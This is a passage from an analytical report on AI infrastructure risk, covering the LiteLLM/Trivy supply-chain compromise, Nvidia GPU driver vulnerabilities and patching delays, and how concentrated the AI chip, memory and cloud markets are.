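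The CVE is recorded against Nvidia because Nvidia's set-up created the exposure. But the attack also depended on Ollama's lack of a password, which would not appear in a count of Nvidia's flaws.

### The compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets applications use models from many providers. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole passwords and other credentials.

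The attackers got in through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. According to CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), an intruder stole credentials from the Trivy project on 27 February through an insecure automated process. Trivy's developers revoked the credentials they knew about on 1 March but missed others. On 19 March, attackers used their remaining access to add malicious code to Trivy. The code searched for secrets before running the normal scan, so users could still see the result they expected.

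LiteLLM's automated build system downloaded the Trivy scanner without specifying a version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the scan ran in the same environment as the other steps, including publishing new releases. Long-lived publishing credentials were available there. They believe the altered scanner gave the attackers these credentials. CloudSEK agrees but notes that investigators have not published the exact build job or credential involved.

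The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They did not change the public source code, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

The accounts disagree about how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more plausible. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions. Over the longer period, it would be about 780 a minute, or just under half the normal rate, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations request the latest version.

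The 119,000 downloads are not a count of victims, because an automated system may download the same package many times and the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 was more dangerous because its malicious code ran whenever Python started. A bug also made that code repeatedly start copies of itself, which crashed a computer and helped researchers discover the attack.

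Some people installed LiteLLM without choosing it. SOCRadar names MLflow, CrewAI, DSPy and other AI tools that could bring it in as a dependency. LiteLLM says its own cloud service and official container image were unaffected, as were copies installed from the source code. The official image used fixed versions of its dependencies.

The AI company Mercor was the first organisation to confirm publicly that it was a victim, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor recruits experts to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but it was unclear how.

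Mercor did not explain its figure of "thousands", and a company that has lost data has a reason to present itself as one of many. CloudSEK found more than 2,500 organisations that may have been exposed to the wider campaign, but it warns against treating this as a count of victims. The number of organisations that lost credentials is still unknown.

### Planted and accidental flaws

The ShadowMQ flaw was an accident and could remain in a product for years without causing harm. An attacker who discovered it still had to find a vulnerable server and break in. TeamPCP's code began stealing credentials as soon as it ran, so the attackers didn't need to find each victim.

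Installing a corrected version removes an accidental flaw, but an attack like the one on LiteLLM takes more to repair. Deleting the bad version stops its code from running, but the attackers can still use any passwords they have taken, so victims have to replace every credential the code could have reached. That is difficult to do completely. Trivy's developers had already missed some credentials in their first clean-up, which gave the attackers a way back. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) warns that other criminals are likely to use the stolen data long after the original attack.

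Counts of vulnerabilities by vendor are especially uninformative about planted code. The compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, has one CVE number, CVE-2026-33634, so it adds as much to a total as a minor driver flaw. It would also be counted under Trivy, although it led to the theft of credentials from users of AI software.

Installing updates immediately protects customers against known accidental flaws but exposes them more to flaws planted by attackers. Anyone who kept LiteLLM 1.82.6 during the attack avoided the malicious versions. PyPI suggests a "dependency cooldown", which makes the installer ignore very new releases. It gives three days as an example, and the FBI gives seven. Either would have been long enough for PyPI to remove the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of Telnyx, another package TeamPCP altered. The malicious Telnyx versions were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

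The same delay could leave a customer open to attack if a release fixes a serious accidental flaw. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, therefore skip the cooldown for security updates by default. A cooldown also depends on someone examining the new release during the wait. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If every user waited three days, PyPI would have to rely more on researchers who scan packages before anyone installs them.

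## Which reported flaws are attacked and how long fixes take to arrive

Waiting a few days to install an update is reasonable if attackers are unlikely to exploit the flaw in the meantime. Attackers never exploit most reported flaws, but they begin exploiting a few within days, and the length of a vendor's CVE list is a poor guide to which ones.

### How few flaws attackers use

In August 2026, the security company Expel published a study of more than 1,250 flaws in 50 AI products. It found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of the flaws, or about 53.

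Expel's "evidence" includes reports of attacks and entries in the KEV catalogue, but also vendors' advisories, changes in EPSS scores and public code that demonstrates an attack. Such code shows only that an attack is possible, and an EPSS score is a forecast. One of the OpenClaw flaws on Expel's list has an EPSS score of only 2.44%. The share of flaws that criminals have used could therefore be well below 4.2%.

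The count may also be too low. Expel gives figures for ten products, and nine of them have exactly three flaws with evidence of exploitation, whether out of 30 for Ollama or 161 for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. The tenth, Langflow, which people use to build AI applications, has six out of 121. Expel discusses those same flaws as each product's "top" ones, so the numbers probably reflect how many it chose to write about. The ten products together have 33 such flaws out of 770, or 4.3%, so the headline figure may come from the same selection.

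This makes the study much less useful for testing whether products with more reported flaws are attacked more often. It also provides no direct evidence about Nvidia, because none of the ten products is Nvidia's.

Black Kite, which monitors the security of companies' suppliers, reached a much smaller number. Dikbiyik (2026), in *2026 Supply Chain Vulnerability Report*, concluded that only 58 of more than 48,000 flaws published in 2025 posed a genuine threat to companies' supply chains. Black Kite selected them as follows:

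1. Researchers chose 1,240 high-priority flaws to examine by hand. Black Kite (2026) left out flaws that were "strictly internal", highly theoretical or confined to obscure hardware.
2. They kept the 329 that an outsider could detect on a company's internet-facing systems.
3. They kept the 58 of those with an EPSS score above 60%.

Black Kite then matches flaws to the companies that appear to run the affected products. It linked one 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-26465, to about 108,000 companies.

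A flaw in a GPU driver will almost never pass the second step, because an outsider can't see from the internet which driver a server runs. The list of 58 flaws is therefore no evidence that driver flaws are safe. It also leaves out more than nine in ten of the flaws that attackers have exploited, which Dikbiyik puts at about 800.

Dikbiyik defends the second step by arguing that attackers will not exploit a flaw at scale if they cannot find it from outside. That is reasonable for flaws in web servers, but the compromise of LiteLLM is a counterexample, since its victims installed the malicious code themselves.

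Expel and Black Kite both sell help with the problem they describe. Expel monitors customers' systems and advises them on which flaws to fix first. Reporting that a few urgent flaws are hidden among thousands of others helps sell such services. Black Kite's requirement that a flaw be visible from outside also matches what it can detect about its customers' suppliers.

The table compares the results with the number of flaws CISA added to its KEV catalogue in 2025, which Dikbiyik also reports. Some of those additions were older flaws, so the resulting percentage is approximate.

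| Measure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI flaws with evidence of exploitation, broadly defined (Expel) | About 53 of 1,250 | 4.2% |
| Flaws published in 2025 that attackers used (Dikbiyik) | About 800 of 48,000 | 1.7% |
| Additions to the KEV catalogue in 2025 | 245, compared with 48,000 new records | 0.5% |
| Critical to supply chains (Dikbiyik) | 58 of 48,000 | 0.1% |

The highest figure is about 35 times the lowest, mostly because the definitions differ. Even under Expel's broad definition, there is no sign of exploitation for 95% of AI flaws.

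### Nvidia, Arm and Qualcomm in the KEV catalogue

CISA appears never to have listed an Nvidia flaw in the KEV catalogue. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23277* (2025), CISA knew of no exploitation of that flaw, a memory error in the kernel part of Nvidia's driver, and judged that attackers could not easily automate an attack. *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*, from heise, also found no reports of attacks on the driver flaws that Nvidia fixed in October 2025.

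Nvidia's flaws probably attract fewer known attacks than average, but their absence from CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is only modest evidence of this. In 2025, CISA added about one flaw to the catalogue for every 200 new CVE records. At that rate, the 597 Nvidia flaws that AKAOMA had counted by January 2026 would have produced about three entries. If each flaw had an independent one-in-200 chance of being added, there would be no entries about 5% of the time.

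Arm has published fewer flaws than Nvidia, yet CISA has listed at least seven in the drivers for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are in many Android phones. In June 2025, CISA also listed three flaws in graphics hardware and drivers from Qualcomm, another large supplier of phone chips, after Google found signs of limited, targeted attacks.

In December 2022, Google found spyware aimed at Samsung phone users in the United Arab Emirates. Victims received a link to a page that exploited flaws in the phone's browser, which gave the attackers control of the browser but not of the whole phone. The attackers then used a flaw in the driver for Arm's Mali GPU to gain kernel privileges, which gave them access to the rest of the phone. Arm had fixed this flaw in January 2022, but Samsung's latest software still lacked the fix eleven months later.

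### Why known attacks on Nvidia's drivers are rare

One explanation is that most of these flaws require local access. Cybersecurity Help lists local access as the way to exploit all the flaws in Nvidia's May 2026 driver bulletin.

The Mali flaws attacked on phones also required local access, which the attackers got through the browser. Needing local access is a strong barrier only where attackers have no easy way to get it or little to gain afterwards. A spyware company can earn a lot by taking over one politician's phone, whereas an intruder on a company's AI server may already be able to read the model and its data without attacking the driver.

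Attackers also have easier targets. According to Expel, all six Langflow flaws on its list let an attacker's input decide what code runs or whose credentials that code uses. CVE-2025-3248, for example, lets an attacker run code on a Langflow server without logging in. The table compares EPSS scores for some flaws on Expel's list with those for two Nvidia driver flaws. The score for CVE-2022-31617 comes from *CVE-2022-31617* (2022), a record kept by CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, and the score for CVE-2026-24187 is the early one from CVELogic.

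| Flaw | Product | Estimated chance of exploitation within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Langflow | 100% |
| CVE-2024-37032 | Ollama | 89.63% |
| CVE-2026-42208 | LiteLLM | 89.42% |
| CVE-2026-25253 | OpenClaw | 8.02% |
| CVE-2022-31617 | Nvidia's Windows driver | 0.24% |
| CVE-2026-24187 | Nvidia's Linux driver | 0.01% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference between the products, because Expel picked the flaws most likely to attract attacks and the two Nvidia flaws are ordinary examples. The low EPSS scores for driver flaws may also partly reflect missing data. EPSS is trained on past attacks, many of which were detected by sensors in network traffic, and those sensors can't detect an attack on a driver because it happens inside the machine.

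A third explanation is that attackers do exploit Nvidia's drivers but nobody notices. Most security software monitors files and programs on the main processor and detects little of what happens on the GPU. An attacker who takes over the kernel can also switch that software off. Google and several human-rights groups have spent years examining phones for spyware, but no one has published comparable investigations of GPU servers.

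The breach at NHN Cloud late in 2026 shows that attacks on Nvidia's drivers do happen and that the KEV catalogue can miss them. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. NHN Cloud has not disclosed which driver flaw the attackers used, so CISA has no specific CVE to list.

Nvidia's products have fewer known attacks than products such as Langflow, probably mostly because the latter are easier targets. Criminals have little reason to develop a complicated driver attack when a single web request will do. The available data can't rule out a large number of undetected attacks.

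### GreenSection, an exploit published before a fix

The researcher Chaotic Eclipse, also known as Nightmare Eclipse, released GreenSection, an exploit for Nvidia's Windows software, before a fix existed. It was public by 31 August 2026, when Antipov (2026) reported on the researcher's latest releases in *NightmareEclipse устал ломать Windows. На сей раз досталось Avast и NVIDIA*.

Paganini (2026), in *Chaotic Eclipse Released GreenSection, A PoC For NVIDIA Memory Corruption Zero-Day*, reports that GreenSection exploits an area of memory that several Nvidia programs share and every user of the computer can read and change. The programs check the data in this area but later use data from it again, by which time an attacker may have altered it. This can make a program write outside its permitted memory. In the demonstration, the user starts an application that draws 3D graphics, runs the exploit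 and presses Enter, and the application crashes.

Crashing a computer does not give an attacker control of it. The researcher acknowledged that GreenSection did not immediately provide full system privileges, but said it could be used against other users of the same machine and invited others to develop it further. This is a realistic concern because attackers later used some of the same researcher's exploits for Microsoft products.

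SecurityWeek's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* reports that Kaspersky released a fix on 31 August and that the maker of Avast antivirus also fixed its flaw. The security company CrowdStrike told customers to turn off the affected feature while it investigated. Nvidia said it was looking into the cause and the right remedy. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed that the Kaspersky, Avast and CrowdStrike exploits worked, but did not mention Nvidia's.

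Nvidia's next large driver bulletin came on 30 September. Security NEXT lists faulty access controls among the flaws fixed, and Nvidia had described GreenSection the same way. The GreenSection fix may well have been in that release, but Security NEXT does not link any of the 114 flaws to the exploit. If the fix was included, Windows users had gone without one for at least 30 days after the exploit became public. No attacks using GreenSection are publicly known. Most AI servers run Linux, so the exploit was mainly a problem for workstations and gaming computers.

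### From Nvidia to the running machine

A fix can be available before customers know they need it. Nvidia announced 15 driver flaws on 19 May 2026, but its GeForce driver of 28 April already contained the fixes, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users, so make sure you've updated*. Customers who install every update had the fixes three weeks before the announcement. Others had no particular reason to hurry, while a skilled attacker could compare the old and new drivers to find out what Nvidia had changed.

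The next steps depend on who runs the machine. OSG told its member sites about the May fixes almost immediately, but each site had to update its own computers. Amazon, which repackages the driver for its own version of Linux, didn't release the fixed driver until 8 June, 20 days after Nvidia's bulletin.

On a server with vGPU software, two parties may have to install updates to fix a flaw. According to AhnLab, CVE-2026-24187 affected both the guest driver and the Virtual GPU Manager, which Nvidia supplies for several hypervisors, including VMware vSphere and XenServer. A cloud provider can update the manager, but customers usually have to update the driver in their own virtual machines. If the provider offers a ready-made disk image with an old driver, new virtual machines created from it will have the flaw even after the fix comes out.

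Computer makers add another step between Nvidia's fixes and the customer. Dell's advisory *DSA-2026-015* offers Nvidia driver fixes for Dell's personal computers but warns that its list of affected versions may be incomplete. For servers, the maker may refer the customer to Nvidia, as Dell did with a firm that manages a financial company's machines.

The firm's list in *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)* appears to cover eleven servers with 55 GPUs, running five versions of the driver. Only 20 of the GPUs had a version with the fix, and 31 needed an update.

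The other four GPUs, all in one server, used a driver from branch 575. That branch may have been vulnerable even though the CVE record doesn't list it. GCVE shows that it contained CVE-2025-23277 in the summer of 2025. By October, heise's list of repaired Linux drivers included branches 535, 570 and 580 but not 575, probably because Nvidia had stopped maintaining it. If so, the firm would have to move the server to another branch, which is a bigger change than installing a newer version of the same one.

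Because the network was isolated, staff had to carry in each update and get it approved. The isolation blocks attacks over the internet, but not attacks by a dishonest employee or by malicious code in a package that staff bring in. Whether the update is urgent depends mainly on how many people can run programs on those servers and how far the company trusts them.

### Finding out which machines are affected

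Large organisations rely on scanners to find vulnerable software. A scanner needs data on exactly which products and versions have a flaw, and for years many got it from NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). For example, the NIST entry in CIRCL's record of CVE-2022-31617 identifies Nvidia's Windows driver by a standard code and gives 471.11 as the first affected version, so a program can compare it with a list of installed software. NIST did similar work on another Nvidia driver flaw, recorded in NVD's *CVE-2024-0090*.

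Since NIST stopped analysing every record in April 2026, it has prioritised flaws that are listed in the KEV catalogue or that affect software the US government uses or classes as critical. Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST may never analyse them.

Under the new policy, NIST focuses on flaws that are known to be dangerous, which makes sense with so many records. But if a flaw qualifies only through the KEV catalogue, NIST starts analysing it after someone has been attacked. Some of Nvidia's software may qualify on other grounds, since US agencies use its GPUs. Otherwise, customers will depend on Nvidia's own records or on the companies that make scanners.

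Those companies do not cover every flaw either. Expel checked whether three well-known scanners had tests for the flaws on its list. They had two of the nine possible tests (22%) for the three flaws in Hugging Face software, and all of the possible tests for Ollama. Expel looked at only one of the relevant sets of tests from Tenable, so the true coverage may be higher.

### How long customers take

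The cloud security company Orca reported in 2026 that 99.9% of AI vulnerability alerts with an available fix remained unpatched. Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* also reports that 81.2% of companies running AI packages had at least one known flaw in them, and 74.1% had at least one critical flaw.

These figures cover AI software packages in customers' cloud accounts, such as tools for building agents, and not GPU drivers. They count alerts, not machines or companies, so one old package with twenty known flaws could produce twenty alerts on every server that uses it.

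The 99.9% may be so high partly because of how Orca counts alerts. If an alert disappears once the customer installs the fix, almost every remaining alert will be unpatched. A company that fixed 900 of 1,000 alerts within a week would then have 100 left, all of them unpatched. Help Net Security does not explain how Orca treats resolved alerts, and the figure does not show how long customers take to install fixes. The share of companies with at least one flaw is easier to interpret, but a single forgotten test server is enough to put a company in that group. Orca sells software that finds such problems, so it benefits from alarming numbers.

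Dikbiyik reports that large companies that use AI to scan for flaws take an average of 14 days to detect one and 21 days to fix it, for a total of 35 days. Smaller suppliers and open-source projects without such tools take 197 days to detect a flaw and 60 to fix it, for a total of 257. Most of the difference is in detection, so telling smaller suppliers about flaws sooner could help more than pressing them to repair faster. These averages cover software in general, and GPU servers have problems of their own.

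### Why GPU servers are slow to restart

To replace Nvidia's driver on a Linux server, administrators must stop every program that uses the GPUs and usually restart the machine. Live patching, which fixes a running Linux kernel without a restart, does not normally cover Nvidia's separately supplied driver.

A company that answers users' questions with a model can update a few servers at a time while the others keep running, but this requires spare GPUs, which many companies avoid buying because of the price. Training is harder to interrupt. A large model may train for weeks on thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so stopping one server can stop the whole job. To install a fix, the operator has to save the model's progress, update the machines, check them and restart training.

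If an operator stops a job on 1,000 GPUs for two hours to install an update, it loses 2,000 GPU-hours, or $5,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. That is small compared with the cost of training a large model, but the operator pays it for every update, and a restart can also reveal faulty hardware or a setting that no longer works. Many operators therefore wait for a planned break and install several updates together. On shared research clusters, administrators often stop assigning new jobs to a server and wait for its current ones to finish before updating it, which can take days.

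The new driver also has to work with the CUDA libraries and frameworks that customers use, so careful operators test it first. Updates can also introduce new faults. In November 2026, users found that Nvidia's driver 621.24 for gamers was writing up to 30 GB an hour to their disks, according to *Nvidia breaks driver schedule to rush out GeForce hotfix over SSD burnout* (Gamereactor, 2026). The driver kept rewriting a log file, according to *NVIDIA Hotfix Driver 621.35 Stops GPUs From Thrashing Your SSD* (Lilly, 2026). Nvidia announced a corrected version on 21 November, within a week of the first complaints that Gamereactor describes. The fault affected consumer computers, but a similar one on thousands of servers could wear out many disks.

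A fix can also fail to remove the flaw. Nvidia's first fix for a flaw in its Container Toolkit, released in 2024, was incomplete, so customers who had installed it had to update again.

Operators also have to install updates from other companies. CrowdStrike counted 1,252 flaws in Microsoft's November 2026 update, including 68 critical flaws and one zero-day. An organisation that treated every fix as an emergency would have little time for other work, and AI-assisted discovery is likely to keep the number of flaws high.

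### How much of a fleet is unpatched

Even an operator that installs every fix will have many vulnerable machines at any given time. Suppose that Nvidia releases a fix every 30 days and an operator takes 20 days to install it, updating the same number of machines each day. The unpatched share falls steadily from 100% to zero, so it averages one half over those 20 days. It is zero for the remaining ten. The average over the whole period is therefore one third:

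*average unpatched share = (20 × ½ + 10 × 0) / 30 = ⅓*

If the operator first tests each fix for ten days, the whole fleet is unpatched during that time. The average doubles to two thirds, although the installation itself is no slower:

*average unpatched share = (10 × 1 + 20 × ½) / 30 = ⅔*

Less frequent releases lower the average unpatched share without making anyone safer, because the share counts only flaws that already have a fix. Nvidia's May and September driver bulletins were 134 days apart. With that interval and no testing, the average unpatched share would be 10/134, or about 7%. A flaw that Nvidia learned about in June and fixed in September would have left every machine vulnerable all summer without changing that figure.

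The order in which the operator updates machines also matters. Suppose a quarter of the fleet runs programs from outside customers, and the operator updates those machines first. At the same pace, this takes five days, so on average only 2.5/30, or about 8%, of them are unpatched. The rest of the fleet waits longer, and its average rises to about 42%. The average for all machines is still one third, but the servers where a stranger could most easily exploit a driver flaw are vulnerable for much less time.

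## How far AI depends on a few suppliers at each layer

Operators usually have little choice about which vendor's driver they use, though they can decide which servers to update first. Measuring this dependence on vendors requires figures on sales, computing capacity and factories.

### Nvidia's share by revenue and by computing capacity

Estimates of Nvidia's share of accelerators, the chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, range from about 60% to 95%, depending on what is counted.

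The lower figures are shares of computing capacity. The research group Epoch AI measures this in "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia GPU, in its *AI Chip Sales* database. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The calculation uses chips' specifications on paper, and real performance can differ.

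Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses the same measure and gives Nvidia 65.5% of the capacity that five companies shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of all available AI computing capacity at over 60%, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put it at about three-fifths in November.

Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 90%, probably by revenue. 郑's *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗？* (2026) reports the highest estimate, from the consultancy Futurum, of 95% for Nvidia and about 4.5% for AMD. Futurum's figures cover only data-centre GPUs, so they leave out Google's TPUs, the largest rival to Nvidia's chips.

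Prices explain much of the gap between NVIDIA's share of revenue and its share of computing capacity. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026, and Huxiu puts its margin about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. If two companies each supply the same computing capacity at a production cost of $25, the one with a 75% margin charges $100 and the one with a 55% margin charges about $56. The first company then receives 64% of their combined revenue for supplying half the capacity.

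Capacity is the better measure of how much AI work runs on Nvidia's chips, but neither measure counts the organisations that use them. A thousand small companies that each rent one Nvidia GPU add less to Nvidia's share than one large data centre filled with its chips.

Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, reached two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's figure for the end of 2025. But Nvidia's data-centre revenue also rose by 110% in the year to October, so the growth in TPUs doesn't show that Nvidia's share is collapsing. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training models to running them.

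### The concentration index

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) turns a set of market shares into a single number. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Three suppliers with 80%, 10% and 10% of a market give:

*HHI = 80² + 10² + 10² = 6,400 + 100 + 100 = 6,600*

Squaring makes the largest supplier count most. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

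Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025 give the following result for accelerators.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6% | 4,298 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 9 |
| All five | 4,515,000 | 100% | 4,823 |

A concentration index of about 4,800 is close to the 5,000 that a market with two equal suppliers would score. The figure is approximate, because chip companies don't consistently publish their sales and most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If Google had shipped 50% more chips, the index would be about 4,400. The choice of market changes the index far more, as Futurum's shares of data-centre GPUs give just over 9,000.

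### Rival chips from the same factories

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's and AMD's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs and Broadcom places the orders with TSMC. A customer that buys from both Nvidia and Google to spread its risk therefore still depends on TSMC.

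Market shares by designer therefore understate how far AI depends on a few suppliers. If TSMC made all the chips in the table except Huawei's, its share was 97% and the concentration index for manufacturing was about 9,400, almost twice the index for design. Both figures may be slightly too low, since investigators have found TSMC parts inside some of Huawei's chips.

TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a layer of silicon so data can move between them quickly. Limited packaging capacity has held back the supply of AI chips several times since 2023. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the chips.

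Memory is another bottleneck. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked on top of one another. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. With only three suppliers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index can't fall below 3,333, even if their shares are equal.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a modest part of the price of a GPU, but GPUs can't ship without enough of it. Epoch AI puts its cost at $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the 141 GB in an Nvidia H200 cost between about $1,400 and $2,800. That is roughly 5% to 10% of the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2024, which was about $28,000.

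Nvidia protects itself by ordering far ahead. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that its supply commitments, which are mostly promises to buy parts and factory capacity, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Nvidia spent about $29 billion on the goods it sold that quarter. At that rate the commitments would last more than three years, though Nvidia is growing and will probably use them sooner.

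These orders make shortages less likely for Nvidia's customers, but they also make it harder for competitors to fill the gap if a shortage occurs. To replace Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025, the other four designers in the table would have had to ship 2.9 times as much as they did. Three of them would have needed the extra capacity from TSMC.

### Networks, clouds and acquisitions

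Accelerators that train a model together constantly exchange data, so the network between them matters almost as much as the chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia earned $20.4 billion from networking in the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year, or 15.5% of its data-centre revenue. In Nvidia's large racks, 72 GPUs communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's own technology, so a company that chooses the GPUs largely accepts Nvidia's network too.

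Buyers have more choice in the equipment that connects racks. They can use Nvidia's InfiniBand or Ethernet equipment, or Ethernet switches from companies such as Arista and Cisco. Many of those switches contain Broadcom's chips. A company that replaces Nvidia's GPUs with TPUs and Nvidia's switches with another vendor's Ethernet switches may then depend on Broadcom for both.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share overstates how concentrated the rental market is, because Meta, for one, uses most of its chips itself. The table below uses 2025 estimates of cloud spending by Synergy Research Group and of HBM shipments by Counterpoint Research, both of which sell market research.

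| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design, by capacity | Nvidia 66%, Google 22% | 4,800 |
| Manufacture of those accelerators | TSMC 97% | 9,400 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 62%, Micron 21%, Samsung 17% | 4,600 |
| Cloud infrastructure of all kinds | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | At least 1,400 |

Of these layers, chip manufacturing at TSMC is the most concentrated and cloud services are the least, although customers deal with a cloud company every day and may never think about TSMC.

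Nvidia is also buying companies at other layers. In December 2025 it bought SchedMD, the main developer of the job scheduler Slurm, so people who run Slurm on AMD's chips now depend on Nvidia too. In November 2026, secwatch.observer reported that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face.

### Large buyers with chips of their own

Nvidia's market share overstates how much its biggest customers depend on it. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, Google would lose some of its growth and some cloud customers, but it could still train and run its own models. Google's purchases of Nvidia GPUs still count fully towards Nvidia's share.

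Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips, and OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom. Huxiu points out that these alternatives lack scale and that Google and Amazon still spend most of their investment budgets on Nvidia's products. Part of that spending is for cloud customers who ask for Nvidia GPUs, so Google's cloud business needs Nvidia as long as that demand lasts, even though Google may not need it for its own models.

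Four or five customers made up about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI, but customers other than the largest cloud companies account for a growing share. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's sales were $60.1 billion to the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the second group were up 195% on a year earlier, and its share of data-centre revenue rose from about 31% to 44%.

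Few of these smaller customers could design a chip. Nvidia's Colette Kress told analysts in August that a huge market of customers had no interest in doing so, according to 郑. Nvidia's overall share could therefore fall while more organisations come to depend on it completely.

### What keeps users on CUDA

Most AI developers write in PyTorch and never write CUDA code themselves, and AMD maintains software that lets PyTorch run on its GPUs. A model built only from PyTorch's standard parts may need few changes to run there, but everything around those parts is harder to move.

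Many companies have written their own GPU routines in CUDA to make models faster or cheaper to run. Nvidia's engineers have also spent years tuning libraries such as cuDNN, which handles common neural-network calculations, for each new chip. A competitor's chip can have a lower price but cost more to use if its libraries are less well tuned. For example, if it costs 30% less but does 60% as much work, each answer costs 17% more (0.7 / 0.6 ≈ 1.17).

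Tools and skills also tie developers to Nvidia. A team used to Nvidia's debuggers and performance tools has to learn new ones if it switches to another company's chips, and employers can more easily hire engineers who know CUDA. Students can learn CUDA on an ordinary gaming card, while TPUs are available mainly through a cloud. Nvidia's licence also forbids users from translating the output of its CUDA tools for use on other companies' chips, which discourages one way of moving existing software to them.

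Nvidia argues that flexibility matters as well. Its vice-president Ian Buck said that a chip made for a single model might be efficient but would fix that model's design in silicon and rule out later improvements. This is a good argument against single-model chips, but it applies only weakly to TPUs and Trainium chips, which are programmable and can run many models.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts which chips researchers name in their papers, and Nvidia's remain the default. Mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 to 472 in a year, and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7%, although TPU shipments were growing quickly. So papers are a poor measure of which chips companies run their models on, but they show what new researchers learn to use.

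### The cost of moving

The largest AI developers have decided that it is worth moving part of their work off Nvidia's chips. In one week of October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy Google's TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them, and a filing by Anthropic showed about $400 billion of computing commitments tied to them (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Google says nearly 100 customers use TPUs. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that AMD was already persuading customers to switch before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November.

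Using several kinds of chip creates extra engineering work, as Anthropic has found. It runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, each of which needs its own tuning. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse. A wrong setting on its TPU servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a separate error in the TPU's compiler made the software overlook the most likely next word. Neither fault affected the Nvidia version, so engineers had to find out why the same model behaved differently on different machines.

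AI is making code much less work to translate. In January 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had converted a CUDA program to AMD's ROCm platform in about half an hour. AMD had offered an automatic translator for years, but an agent can also fix errors and try again. This single example doesn't show how well the method works on large systems, or whether the converted program runs as fast as the original.

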